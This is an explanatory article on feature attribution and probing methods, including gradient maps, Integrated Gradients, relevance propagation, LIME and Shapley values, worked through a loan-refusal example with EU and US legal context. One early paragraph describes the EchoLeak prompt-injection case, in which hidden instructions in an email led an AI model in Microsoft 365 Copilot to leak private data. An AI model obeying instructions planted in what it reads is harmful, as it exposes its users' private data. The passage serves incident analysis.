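# Feature attribution and probing: finding which inputs drove an AI decision

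## What it means for an input to drive a decision

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. Each technique splits one input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a paragraph of text, into input features, which can be fields, pixels, words or sentences. It then gives each feature a score meant to measure its influence on that output. Researchers use other techniques, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, to find out what a model represents in the numbers it computes between input and output. Both kinds of technique exist because modern models learn their rules from data, so nobody can look the rules up.

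The people who need such explanations are often those affected by the decision. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as not creditworthy. The company that made the assessment told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her showed a very good credit standing, and the Austrian court handling her case saw clear signs that the explanation did not match the facts. The EU court held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Telling her how much a change in her data would have changed the result might satisfy that right, though a formula alone would not.

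US lenders must similarly give refused applicants specific reasons. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The bureau confirmed in May 2026 that this duty applies in full to machine-learning models, including "uninterpretable" ones, according to Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*.

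Incident investigators ask the same question to judge whether a fix is adequate. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a browser or a mailbox, read a lot of text that their users didn't write. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's assistant 365 Copilot. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the underlying language model reveal private data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public advisories don't explain why the agent complied. The system may have failed to separate the hidden text from its user's requests, or it may have classified the text as malicious and followed it anyway. These faults would probably need different repairs, so an investigator who doesn't know which fault occurred cannot judge whether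 the patch is adequate.

Ezell and colleagues argue that to find out what drove a decision, investigators need logs of everything the model read and wrote, including its written reasoning, which does not always match the reasoning that produced the action. In serious cases, they also need access to the same model version to reconstruct the incident. The logs can be deleted quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

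Developers want to catch a model that gets the right answer for a bad reason. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites the well-known example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

### From input to output

Attribution treats a model as a function. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it as f, which takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a single number f(x). In a credit model, each xᵢ is a field of the application and f(x) is the score. A classifier with many categories produces a score for each, and the analyst picks one to explain. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and outputs a score for every token that could come next.

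A neural network computes f in layers. In a simple network, the first layer computes h₁ = σ(W₁x + v₁), the next computes h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + v₂), and so on, until the last layer computes the score from the previous layer's output. Training sets the weights W and the constants v. The function σ is a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The lists h₁, h₂ and so on are the network's activations for the input x.

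Most of the difficulty in attribution arises because σ lets the effect of one input feature depend on the values of all the others. Without σ, the whole stack would reduce to one weighted sum, and attribution would be almost trivial, since each feature would contribute its weight times its value.

Current language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads from that list and adds its own output to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Some components of the layers also move information between tokens, so after a few layers the activations at the word "bank" can reflect whether "river" came earlier in the sentence. A finding about the activations at one token may therefore involve other tokens too.

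Two operations, the gradient and the intervention, recur in nearly every method. For each input feature xᵢ, the gradient gives the rate ∂f/∂xᵢ at which the output f changes when xᵢ changes by a tiny amount. A single backward pass through the layers computes all these rates. An intervention is a deliberate change made to see how the output responds. The experimenter may delete a sentence from the input, or replace the activations at one layer with those from a different input and run the remaining layers.

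### Four questions that sound alike

"Did this input matter?" can mean at least four things, and each has its own family of methods. In the table, x′ is the baseline, the reference input that a method compares with the actual input.

| Question | What the method computes | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: would a small change in this input change the output? | The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ at the actual input | Gradient maps |
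| Removal: would taking this input away change the output? | f(x) minus the output without xᵢ | Occlusion and other deletion tests |
| Credit: what share of the output belongs to this input? | Scores that add up to f(x) − f(x′) | Shapley values, integrated gradients, relevance propagation |
| Presence: does the model hold information about this input? | How well activations predict a property of the input | Probes; sparse autoencoders, which look for such properties without labels |

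The answers can differ for the same decision. Suppose a credit score rises with income up to €50,000 a year and then stays flat. For an applicant who earns €80,000, a euro more or less makes no difference, so the sensitivity is zero. But setting the income to €0 would lower the score a great deal.

Removing an input creates its own problem. A model with an income field needs some number there, and whatever the experimenter fills in is a new input, possibly an unusual one. Wang and colleagues point out that when the score drops after a removal, it is hard to tell whether the model lost something important or merely reacted to the damaged input. Counterfactual explanations are closely related to the removal test. They look for a minimal change to the input that would alter the prediction. The EU court's suggestion about varying the customer's data is close to this.

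Credit is the least determined of the four. Only one output constrains the d scores, so infinitely many divisions are possible, as Wang and colleagues note. Researchers narrow the choice by requiring certain properties. The best known is completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. Completeness still allows many divisions, and it makes the result depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list common baselines: all zeros, the population average, samples from the training data, and a blurred copy of an image.

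The choice of reference can also change the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the US rule, accepts two ways of picking those reasons. A lender may name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 10 for payment history, people who just passed average 15 and 25 on these factors, and all applicants average 30 and 28. The main reason is then payment history under the first method and income under the second, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

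Unlike the other three questions, the presence question is not about the output. A model can hold information that it never uses for the decision, which is the main problem with probes.

### Association and causal influence

The four questions draw on an older distinction between association and causal influence. Two things are associated if one helps predict the other, whereas one causally influences the other if directly changing only the first also changes the second. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. The results can be read as causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and authors rarely state those assumptions.

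The claim that income drove a loan decision can be about the model or about the applicant's actual circumstances. Anyone with access to the model can test whether editing the income field changes its score. It is harder to tell whether the applicant would get the loan if she really earned more, since a higher income might also have prevented a missed payment. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction for a model's internals: a probe describes what can be decoded from the activations, and it supports a causal claim only once someone changes those activations and observes the effect.

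The causes of a decision also differ from the causes of its outcome. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on the camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed a hidden bump threw the car off the road. Without the debris, the software would have represented the sign differently. The bump caused the crash but not the decision, since the car would have driven at 50 without it. Feature attribution can at best find causes that reached the model through its input, like the sign and the debris, so it cannot find the bump.

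### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons the model never used and has no cause to doubt them.

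Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. Even if people make better decisions with the explanation, it may not reflect the model's reasoning. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

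US lending law requires lenders to explain their decisions faithfully. The CFPB requires that the stated reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the real reason was "age of automobile", the lender must name it, even though the applicant may not see its relevance. It would be unlawful to substitute a more natural-sounding reason that the applicant would find easier to accept.

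Jacovi and colleagues judge an explanation successful if it gives a person a picture of the model that further observations do not contradict. On this view, faithfulness is useful but not strictly necessary, and people accept explanations from one another on similar terms. This standard seems reasonable for someone who uses a system daily and can notice when it behaves unexpectedly, but it is much less help to the Austrian customer, who saw only one decision. The expert in her case wanted her to receive a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union left it to the competent authority or court to decide how much protected third-party data she may see.

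Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation short enough to read is an approximation and will be wrong about some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and inputs. This is difficult because an analyst can print out every activation and still not know which ones were reasons for the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore treats all tests of faithfulness as proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

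### A loan refusal with a known rule

A model small enough to read avoids this problem, because the right explanation is known in advance. Suppose a lender computes a refusal score from three fields, each either 0 or 1. Field a records a missed payment, b a low income, and c whether the applicant lives in a certain postcode. The score is

f = a + b − ab

and the lender refuses anyone whose score is 1. The postcode c is on the form, but the formula ignores it. The term −ab stops the score from reaching 2 when both problems are present.

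| Missed payment (a) | Low income (b) | Score f, for either value of c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The applicant whose refusal we want to explain has a = b = c = 1, so f = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the lender refuses her. The second and third rows show that either the missed payment or the low income would have been enough alone, so neither was necessary given the other.

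That makes her refusal hard to explain. A letter that names only the missed payment gives a true reason, but she would be refused again even if she cleared her record and reapplied. Changing one field at a time would suggest that no field on the form mattered. A faithful explanation has to give weight to both a and b, and none to c.

The example includes the postcode to expose methods that mistake association for influence. Suppose nobody has missed a payment, and 60 percent of applicants in the postcode have a low income, compared with 20 percent elsewhere. The lender then refuses 60 percent of applicants from the postcode and 20 percent of the rest. Anyone who studied only the decisions would find that the postcode predicts refusal quite well, even though changing it never changes an applicant's score.

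## Attribution from gradients and relevance propagation

Gradients take less computation to obtain than other starting points for attribution, because the backward pass used to train a neural network also produces them. Wang and colleagues sort gradient methods into four groups. Plain-gradient methods use the gradient only at the actual input. Integrated-gradient methods add up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Bias-gradient methods also give credit to the constants inside the network, and denoising methods average the scores over slightly altered copies of the input. Relevance propagation is closely related, but it replaces the gradient with other rules for passing credit backward.

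### Plain gradients

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to map which parts of a photograph matter to a classifier. Close to a given image, the network behaves almost like a weighted sum of pixel values, and the gradient gives the weights. A colour pixel has three values, each with its own gradient, and the map shows the largest absolute value of the three gradients. A pixel is bright on the map if a small change in its colour would change the class score a lot, but the map doesn't show whether the change would raise or lower the score.

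To attribute a linear model's output to its features, analysts usually multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature. Gradient × input does the same for a network, with the score xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. This score is an attempt to assign credit, whereas the gradient alone measures sensitivity. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a forecast of an investor's capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro adds far more capital if it goes into the second investment. But if she puts €100,000 into the first and €1,000 into the second, the first contributes €105,000 of her capital and the second only €10,000.

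Both methods fail for the refused loan applicant, whose score is f = a + b − ab. If the fields can take any value between 0 and 1, the gradient is (1 − b, 1 − a, 0). At a = b = 1 this is (0, 0, 0), and multiplying by the input leaves it at zero. Her score has saturated because either problem alone is enough for a refusal, so a small change in the other has no effect. Plain gradients do work for applicants with only one ground for refusal. For example, an applicant with only a missed payment would correctly get (1, 0, 0).

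On images, gradient maps also tend to look like speckle, because the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that people cannot tell apart. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces the speckle by adding random noise to n copies of the image and averaging their gradient maps. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) reports that the inventors got sharper maps with noise of about 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values. Averaging does not fix saturation. In the loan example, noise pushes 1 − b above zero as often as below it, so the average is still zero. A cleaner map can also look more plausible without being more faithful to the model.

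*Grad-CAM* (2016) moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer of an image network. Such a layer applies the same pattern detectors all over the image, and each detector k produces a coarse grid of activations Aₖ. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the grid to get one weight ωₖ per detector, and then computes

map = ReLU(Σₖ ωₖAₖ)

where ReLU, the most common choice for σ, replaces negative numbers with zero. The map is smooth but blurry, and it omits evidence against the class. In the original study, the maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. That makes them useful, though people can make better decisions with an explanation that isn't faithful.

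Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, give sharper pictures by discarding negative signals during the backward pass, so they cannot show what counted against an output. Wang and colleagues also note that guided backpropagation fails tests in which researchers randomise the model's weights.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by examining the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, follows the straight line x′ + α(x − x′) as α goes from 0 to 1. The score of input feature i is

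IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the feature's average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the total change in the feature's value. Their example of saturation is a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. From x = 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

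Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In each tiny step along the line, the output changes by the sum of each feature's gradient times the change in that feature. Adding these terms over all steps gives f(x) − f(x′). Grouping the same terms by feature gives the scores, so the scores also sum to f(x) − f(x′).

In practice, the analyst computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages:

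IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the true difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system. They advise users to check the sum and add steps if it is too far from the true difference.

For the loan applicant, the baseline is all zeros, which represents an applicant with neither problem. At each point on the line, a = b = α and the gradient is (1 − α, 1 − α, 0). The average of 1 − α is 1/2, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2, 0), and they add up to f(x) − f(x′) = 1. With 20 steps, the approximation gives 0.475 for each problem, so the total is 5 percent too low. With 300 steps, it gives 0.498 for each. These scores meet the requirements for a faithful explanation of her refusal.

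The baseline (1, 0, 0) represents an applicant who has missed a payment but has a normal income. Field a doesn't change from this baseline, so its score is zero. Field b changes from 0 to 1, but its gradient is 1 − a = 0 along the whole path. The scores are (0, 0, 0).

Both results are correct and complete. An applicant with a missed payment is refused anyway, so there is no difference between her score and the baseline's to explain. Integrated Gradients explains why the output is f(x) rather than f(x′), so a list of scores is incomplete without its baseline. A careless or dishonest lender could remove every reason for a refusal by picking a baseline that it would also refuse. The postcode gets zero with any baseline because its gradient is zero everywhere.

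Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and for which the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image. For text, they use zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word, even though this matches no real text. Neither choice is neutral in general. A feature that equals its baseline value always gets a score of zero, so a black baseline gives no credit to the body of a black dog, however much the classifier relied on it. Wang and colleagues add that zero often has its own meaning in tables. For example, an income of zero is not the same as an unknown income.

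One response, called Expected Gradients, is to average the scores over many baselines from a dataset. Suppose the lender accepts 70 percent of the reference applicants, who have neither problem, and refuses the other 30 percent. Each accepted applicant used as a baseline gives scores of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and each refused one gives (0, 0, 0), so the average is (0.35, 0.35, 0). If the reference group contains only accepted applicants, the scores return to (1/2, 1/2, 0). The analyst still has to choose a comparison group, but that choice is easier to state and defend than the choice of a single baseline. US lenders already make this choice when they pick an average to use in ranking their reasons for refusal.

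Some of the best early evidence for the method came from debugging. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date or yes/no, and found that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, the method gave several atoms in one molecule identical scores even though they had different neighbours. This led the researchers to inspect the architecture, and they found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, which they could check independently of the attributions.

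### The axioms and what they leave open

Sundararajan and colleagues defend Integrated Gradients mainly by the properties it satisfies, because they found no experiment that could separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. The properties are:

- Completeness: the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′).
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. A feature on which the model never depends gets zero.
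- Implementation invariance: two models with the same output for every input get the same scores, whatever their internal structure.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Plain gradients violate sensitivity. In the one-input network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output differs between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 2, yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero. In the loan example with the all-zero baseline, the axioms alone determine the scores, because they require that c get zero, a and b get equal scores, and the total be 1.

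In general, the axioms don't determine a single attribution. Take f = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller value along the whole line from baseline to input. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which features can change, give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. They also claimed that Integrated Gradients is unique in certain respects, but later researchers found counterexamples. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved replacement results, each showing that a different set of axioms singles out the method within a class of attribution methods.

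Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that any linear, complete method that ignores unused features gives

scores = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + remainder

where ∇f(x₀) is the gradient at a chosen point x₀ and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. Under an additional continuity condition, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder. All such methods therefore give nearly the same answer for a nearly linear model. If x₀ is the refused applicant, the gradient term is zero and her whole explanation comes from the remainder. The choice of method matters most in cases like hers, where features interact.

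Implementation invariance is also weaker than it sounds when fields can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a second lender uses the score a + (1 − a)b² and makes the same decision as the first for every applicant. Integrated Gradients from the all-zero baseline now gives (2/3, 1/3, 0), because the line from the baseline passes through fractional values, such as half a missed payment, where the two formulas differ. This doesn't break the axiom, but the attributions change even though the lenders treat every applicant the same way.

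### Other paths from the baseline to the input

The calculation can also take a route other than a straight line. If it raises a from 0 to 1 before raising b, the missed payment gets all the credit, because the score has already saturated when b starts to rise. If it raises b first, low income gets all the credit, and the division is complete in both cases.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several alternative paths and notes that the choice of path strongly affects the quality of the result. Guided Integrated Gradients first moves the features with the smallest gradients, to avoid parts of the path where large gradients add mostly noise. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a baseline colour.

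Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, show how a straight path can produce misleading attributions. They took a function of two inputs with a small bump in its output and moved the bump in a circle around the origin, while explaining the output at a fixed, distant point. The Integrated Gradients scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point, although the bump never came near the point itself. A real model's behaviour on unnatural, half-faded images could distort its attributions in the same way.

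Their alternative, Reveal-IG, starts with a broad distribution of random inputs, narrows it around the actual input, and attributes the resulting change in the model's average output to the input features. This reduces the distortion but does not eliminate it. On 1,000 photographs and two classifiers, Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure they reported, with its largest lead on measures that depend on the sign of a score. Its version for tabular data needs only the model's outputs, so it works for models without gradients, such as ensembles of decision trees.

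A variant can also lack completeness. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over baselines drawn from the line between x′ and x. With uniform sampling, this weights the gradient at each point by α, so points nearer x count more. The refused applicant's attributions become (1/6, 1/6, 0). The two problems still rank equally, but the attributions sum to 2/3 less than the change in the model's score from the original baseline to x. This shortfall equals the average score along the line minus the score at the original baseline.

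### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed a different way to score individual pixels. Their method treats the output score as relevance and distributes it backward through the network one layer at a time. Its main principle is conservation, meaning that the relevance in each layer adds up to the output score.

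Suppose unit j received the amount zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ from each unit i in the layer below. The basic rule, known as the ε-rule, divides j's relevance in proportion to these amounts:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε)] × Rⱼ

If one unit supplied 3 and another 1, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the relevance. The small number ε, which takes the sign of the sum, prevents division by zero. When a layer also adds a constant, the denominator includes that constant, which keeps its own share of the relevance. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that conservation then holds only if the constant counts as an extra unit, so the input features may receive less than the full output.

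*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) and Ancona and colleagues both proved that the ε-rule is equivalent to gradient × input in a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. Relevance passes through a nonlinearity in proportion to the ratio of its output to its input, whereas a gradient passes in proportion to the slope. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not.

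The ε-rule therefore also has the saturation problem. In Sundararajan and colleagues' own example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, all the relevance goes to the constant 1 and none to x, although they credited relevance propagation with avoiding the problem. A related method, DeepLIFT, avoids it here because it works with differences from a baseline. Between the baseline x = 0 and x = 2, the ReLU's output changes by half as much as its input, so DeepLIFT multiplies the change in x, which is 2, by one half and gives x the full credit of 1.

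Bias-gradient methods show how much of a network's output comes from its constants. FullGrad, the best-known of them, splits the output of a ReLU network exactly into a part from the input and a part from the constants. The second part can be informative because the input determines which units are active, and therefore which constants reach the output. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this part alone classified over 30 percent of test images correctly on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 categories.

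A more serious objection is that relevance propagation violates implementation invariance. The loan score shows this if we add the usual rule for products, which splits relevance equally between the factors. When the score is written as a + b − ab, the refused applicant's terms are 1, 1 and −1, and these are also their shares of relevance. Each field in the product gets half of its −1, so the attributions are (1/2, 1/2, 0). The same score can be written as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The product is then zero, so all the relevance goes to the constant and the attributions are (0, 0, 0). Whether the applicant receives any reasons therefore depends on which of two equivalent formulas the programmer chose.

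*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for products of three numbers, a kind of calculation central to transformers. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying the first pair first gives 2, 3 and 4 scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last pair first gives them scores of 12, 6 and 6.

### Relevance in transformers

An attention layer lets each token collect information from others. It compares lists of numbers called queries and keys (Q and K), turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1, and uses these to average further lists called values (V):

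A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = AV

where d is the length of a query. The input thus affects both the content that a token collects and the weights with which it collects it. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, found that gradients fail to identify the contributions of input features reliably in such models. They put this down mainly to attention and to the layers that rescale activations. Their remedy treats the attention weights A and the rescaling factors as constants during the backward pass, so relevance flows only through the values. The drawback is that a word gets no credit for directing attention elsewhere.

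AttnLRP restores that route. It gives half of the relevance of O to V and half to A. It then passes A's half back through the softmax with a linear approximation,

R(Zᵢ) = Zᵢ × (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ Σₖ R(Aₖ))

where Zᵢ is the comparison result behind the weight Aᵢ, and divides the outcome equally between queries and keys. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the whole procedure as the input times a modified gradient, which standard software can compute in one backward pass.

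AttnLRP, the fuller method, is not clearly better than treating attention weights as constants. You et al. compared both methods with the effect of deleting each token, using the language model BERT on two sets of film reviews. Constant attention weights came closer to the deletion results, and helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. suspect that AttnLRP's linear approximation is the cause. When several comparison results are large but similar, the weights look flat, and the approximation misses how much would change if one token disappeared. AttnLRP does better on tests that remove or restore the top-ranked tokens step by step. Transformers also encode the position of each token, and Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions of LRP ignored this part of the input and so violated conservation.

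Relevance can also stop at an internal component instead of continuing to the input. Researchers can test the effect of such a component directly by swapping in its activations from a second input, but doing this for every component is slow. A faster estimate multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the difference and replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ from relevance propagation:

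estimated effect = (activation on the second input − activation on the original) · ρ

They compute ρ by holding attention weights and rescaling factors constant and splitting relevance equally between two signals wherever the network multiplies them. In their experiments, the resulting estimates matched the effects of real replacements more closely than the gradient-based estimates did.

All these rules explain a network with an altered backward pass. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that such changes need careful interpretation, and keeps the exact gradients so that its guarantees apply to the model people actually use. The better reason to trust a modified rule is that its scores predict the effects of real interventions. Both You and colleagues and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues judged their rules this way.

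### Cost

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient × input | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, as far as the last convolutional layer |
| SmoothGrad with n noisy copies | n | n |
| Integrated Gradients with m steps | m | m |
| Expected Gradients with k samples | k | k |
| Reveal-IG on images (50 steps, 10 samples each) | 500 | 500 |
| Relevance propagation, AttnLRP | 1 | 1 |
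| DeepLIFT, RelP | 2 | 1 |

The settings vary between studies. For its comparisons, *FRInGe* (2026) ran Expected Gradients with eight estimates of 16 steps each, or 128 gradients per image, and Blur Integrated Gradients with 100 points. The number of passes these methods need doesn't depend directly on the number of input features, whereas deleting features one at a time takes a forward pass for each. Ancona and colleagues mention a deletion method that needed up to several hours for a single image.

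## Attribution by removing or varying inputs

Gradient methods need access to a model's internals and useful gradients. Ensembles of decision trees, which are common in finance, have no useful gradients, and an outside auditor can often only submit inputs and read the outputs. Removal methods work in both situations because they change the input, run the model again and compare the results.

### Occlusion

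Occlusion replaces one input feature at a time with a neutral value, such as a grey patch in a photograph, and records how far the output drops.

For the refused loan applicant, with zero as the neutral value, occlusion gives attributions of (0, 0, 0) because either problem alone is enough for a refusal. Yet removing both problems lowers her score from 1 to 0. Occlusion can also overstate the inputs' effect. If the lender refused only applicants with both problems, removing either one would lower her score by 1, so the attributions would add up to 2.

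Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested a similar procedure that removes the most influential words from a text one by one. It did poorly on decision trees, because changing a single word often had no effect on the prediction. An analyst could also remove pairs of features, but 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and some decisions depend on three or more features at once. LIME and Shapley values condense the effects of removing many different combinations into one score per feature.

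### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one input:

1. Split the input into parts that people can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. Write zᵢ = 1 if part i is present and zᵢ = 0 if it is removed.
2. Draw many random combinations of present and removed parts, and run the model on each.
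3. Give each combination the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ is the kernel width. A small σ makes distant combinations count for very little.
4. Choose the formula g(z) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ that minimises the weighted squared error Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², usually with a limit on the number of parts it may use. The slopes wᵢ are the attributions.

The loan form has only eight on/off combinations, so we can run them all and weight them equally. The average refusal score is 1 when the missed payment is present and 1/2 when it is absent, so the slope for the missed payment is 1/2. The slope for low income is also 1/2, and the slope for the postcode is 0. The intercept w₀ is 1/4, so the formula predicts 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 5/4 for the applicant, although her actual score is 1. A straight-line formula cannot reproduce the −ab term, so LIME's attributions are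 not complete in general.

The slopes depend heavily on the kernel width. If each removed field multiplies a combination's weight by q, the slopes for a and b both equal q/(1 + q), which is 1/2 when q = 1 but only 1/10 when q = 1/9. As q approaches zero, so do the slopes, because the fit then depends almost entirely on the applicant and her nearest neighbours, who are all refused. A very narrow kernel therefore makes the same mistake as occlusion and gives a and b almost no credit.

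Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, found that LIME's explanations of a random forest that classifies wines depended on the kernel width. For one wine, all of LIME's coefficients were zero at a width of 0.1, and raising the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. They found no explanation for the default. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that for a linear model LIME's coefficients are, on average, proportional to the gradient, but that poor settings can make LIME miss important features.

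For tables, LIME also divides each numeric column into bins, typically four with equal shares of the data, and zᵢ records whether a sampled value falls in the same bin as the applicant's. The explanation then gives the effect of having an income in a certain range, which people find easier to read than a slope per euro. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that a field the model never uses gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise.

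In LIME's original tests, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words each prediction depended on. LIME found more than 90 percent of those words on average. This is direct evidence that LIME faithfully identifies which words mattered, but not that it correctly measures how much each one mattered.

The famous classifier that recognised wolves by the snow comes from the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately gave it this flaw by training it on 20 hand-picked photographs, to see if people would notice. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

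### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. When the method is applied to a model, the members are the input features, and a group's earnings are the model's output when only those features are present. Starting from no features, they are added one at a time, and each is credited with the change in output when it is added. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

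The loan form's three fields can be added in six orders. With absent fields set to zero, the score rises from 0 to 1 when either the missed payment or low income is added, and stays there. The missed payment comes before low income in three orders and after it in the other three, so each gets 1/2. The postcode never changes the score, so the values are (1/2, 1/2, 0).

Many orders put the same features ahead of feature i. Grouping those orders gives the usual formula for d features:

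φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients does, together with two properties that concern sets of features:

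- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set get equal values.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any set gets zero.

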